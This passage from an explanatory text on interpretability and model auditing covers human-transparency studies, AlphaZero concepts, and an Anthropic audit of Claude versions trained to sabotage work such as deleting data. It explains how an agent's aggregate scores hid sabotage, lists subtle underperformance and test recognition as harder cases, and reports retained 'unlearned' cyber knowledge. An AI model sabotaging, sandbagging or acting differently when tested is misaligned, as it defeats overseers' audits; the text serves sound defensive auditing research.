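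Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They held that interpretability can't be measured directly, only through how people respond when something about a model is changed. So they varied how many inputs the model had and whether people could see its workings. They then measured whether people could predict the model's output, how far people's own estimates differed from it, and whether people noticed the model's errors.

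In a study published in 2021, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some saw how the model had calculated them. People who saw a model with few inputs and visible workings were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the workings were less able to notice and correct it than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

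Suppose a model estimates an apartment's price by adding $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $200,000. It prices a 700-square-foot apartment at $1.4 million with three bathrooms and $800,000 with one. Someone who checks the arithmetic will find it correct, but someone who sees only the $1.4 million may be quicker to question whether anyone would pay that much for such a small apartment.

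The doctors did catch the asthma error in the pneumonia rules, but they were experts checking whether a rule made medical sense, not using it to judge a patient. This suggests that a bank should have specialists study the model before it goes into use, rather than count on clerks to spot errors just because the screen shows the weights. A radiologist using a concept bottleneck model might likewise overlook a wrong score.

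### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

An auditor may also fail to recognise a concept because no person has it yet. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, so it could have discovered things no chess player knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal states and tried to teach them to people.

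Researchers studying the chess concepts AlphaZero had learned kept only those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters solved positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choice of moves, and then tried new positions. All four improved. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but are able to understand.

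That is encouraging for anyone who fears that a network's concepts will be too strange to learn. But the study had only four players, and they all had the same lessons, so we can't tell how much they gained from learning the concepts and how much from practice. Researchers also used AlphaZero's internals only to choose good examples of its play, and the players learned from those examples rather than by reading its activations.

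The lessons worked because AlphaZero's moves could be trusted as the right answers. An auditor can't assume that a system's answers are right, because the audit is meant to check them. If the bank's network used an unfamiliar concept to refuse loans, examples might teach a clerk to predict its refusals. The clerk would still need other evidence, such as repayment records, to find out whether the concept reflects risk or indirectly identifies the applicant's district.

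### Checking the AI that does the reading

A large model has too many neurons and produces too many conversations for people to read, so AI agents increasingly read them instead. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested how far it can rely on these agents. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and used two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

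The auditor classified all five correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each would do this once in 32 attempts on average. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but this evidence disappeared from the overall summaries. Suppose 10 out of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is then 2.04, too close to a harmless model's 2.00 for anyone to notice. The auditor succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

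This audit looked only at behaviour, but summaries of neurons or circuits can leave out a rare finding in the same way. In two hours, the person could spend less than four seconds on each of 2,100 conversations, so they still relied on the agent's scores to decide what to read. They would probably not have read a sabotage attempt that the agent had scored as harmless.

Descriptions of internal states need checks of their own. A natural language autoencoder contains two language models. The first writes a paragraph z about a state h, and the second, AR, tries to rebuild the state from the paragraph alone. Training makes the average error small:

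L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report quality as the share of variation that the rebuilt states capture:

share = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt states have an error of 0.15, the share is 0.70. The tools in the paper had shares between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high share doesn't make the paragraph true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this objective doesn't require the paragraph to be readable or connected in any way to the meaning of the state. They keep it readable by first training the two models on summaries and by penalising large departures from normal writing. Even so, the paragraphs sometimes include false details, such as naming a king who never appears in the text about a historical dynasty that the model was reading. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs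 at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

Researchers can check some claims by reading the prompt, and test others by editing the paragraph and seeing what the model does. In one case, Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", and the paragraph describing its state at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the paragraph, had the second model turn both versions into states, and added the difference to Claude's own state. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, so there may be errors in the paragraph or in how the second model turns it back into a state.

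Tigges and colleagues similarly tested neuron descriptions by having another model use them to predict when a neuron would fire. Auditors can also mix models that have planted flaws with harmless ones, as Treutlein's group did, and check whether an AI reader flags only the flawed models. AuditBench lacks this control. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent must always offer ten guesses, so the agent's success rate doesn't show what it would report about a model with no hidden behaviour.

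These checks test the claims in a description, so they can't detect what it leaves out. Nanda's worry about incomplete accounts of neurons therefore also applies to machine-written ones. A second AI reader may catch an omission, unless it learned from the same data and misses the same things.

### Flaws that nobody planted

An auditing game measures a *hit rate*, the share of planted flaws that auditors find. Someone who wants to know whether a model is free of hidden tendencies needs the *coverage*, the chance that the audit would find whatever flaw the model actually has. If flaws come in several kinds, then

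coverage = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + s₃h₃ + …

where each h is the hit rate for one kind and each s is that kind's share of the flaws that real models have. A game can estimate h for the kinds that researchers plant. It says nothing about s, or about h for kinds that nobody has thought of.

Suppose an audit finds 90 per cent of flaws of the planted kinds and 10 per cent of all others, and only a fifth of real flaws are of the planted kinds. Its coverage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. If we thought beforehand that the model had a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the audit finds nothing, the chance that it has one is now

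0.2 × (1 − 0.26) / (0.2 × (1 − 0.26) + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

With 90 per cent coverage, it would have fallen to about 0.02. The company could truthfully advertise the 90 per cent hit rate in both cases.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a flaw from ordinary training may be spread more widely. Players in an auditing game also usually know there is something to find, and can stop once they have found it. The saboteurs in Treutlein's audit had not been trained to hide from auditors, and Treutlein and colleagues list subtle underperformance and the ability to recognise a test as harder cases for future work. Even within AuditBench, the average success rate falls from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest,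 and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group future commercial models will resemble.

A wider variety of planted flaws would make the estimate less dependent on one kind of flaw. Repeating the same audit helps less. If a tool has a 1 in 16 chance of finding a flaw, 16 independent runs have about a 64 per cent chance of finding it. More runs will not help, however, if the tool never presents the situation that triggers the flaw.

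Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that developers had trained to forget information useful for cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the models' scores on a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions had dropped towards chance, so the knowledge seemed to be gone. The researchers then compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the models, the correct answer still ranked highest on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

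That measurement used the models' output probabilities and did not require looking inside them, but inspection explained what had happened. In the models that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity than before, which added noise and spoiled the answer without removing the knowledge. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. The study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. It also does not establish that the other nine had lost the knowledge, since a third method might still find the answers in them.
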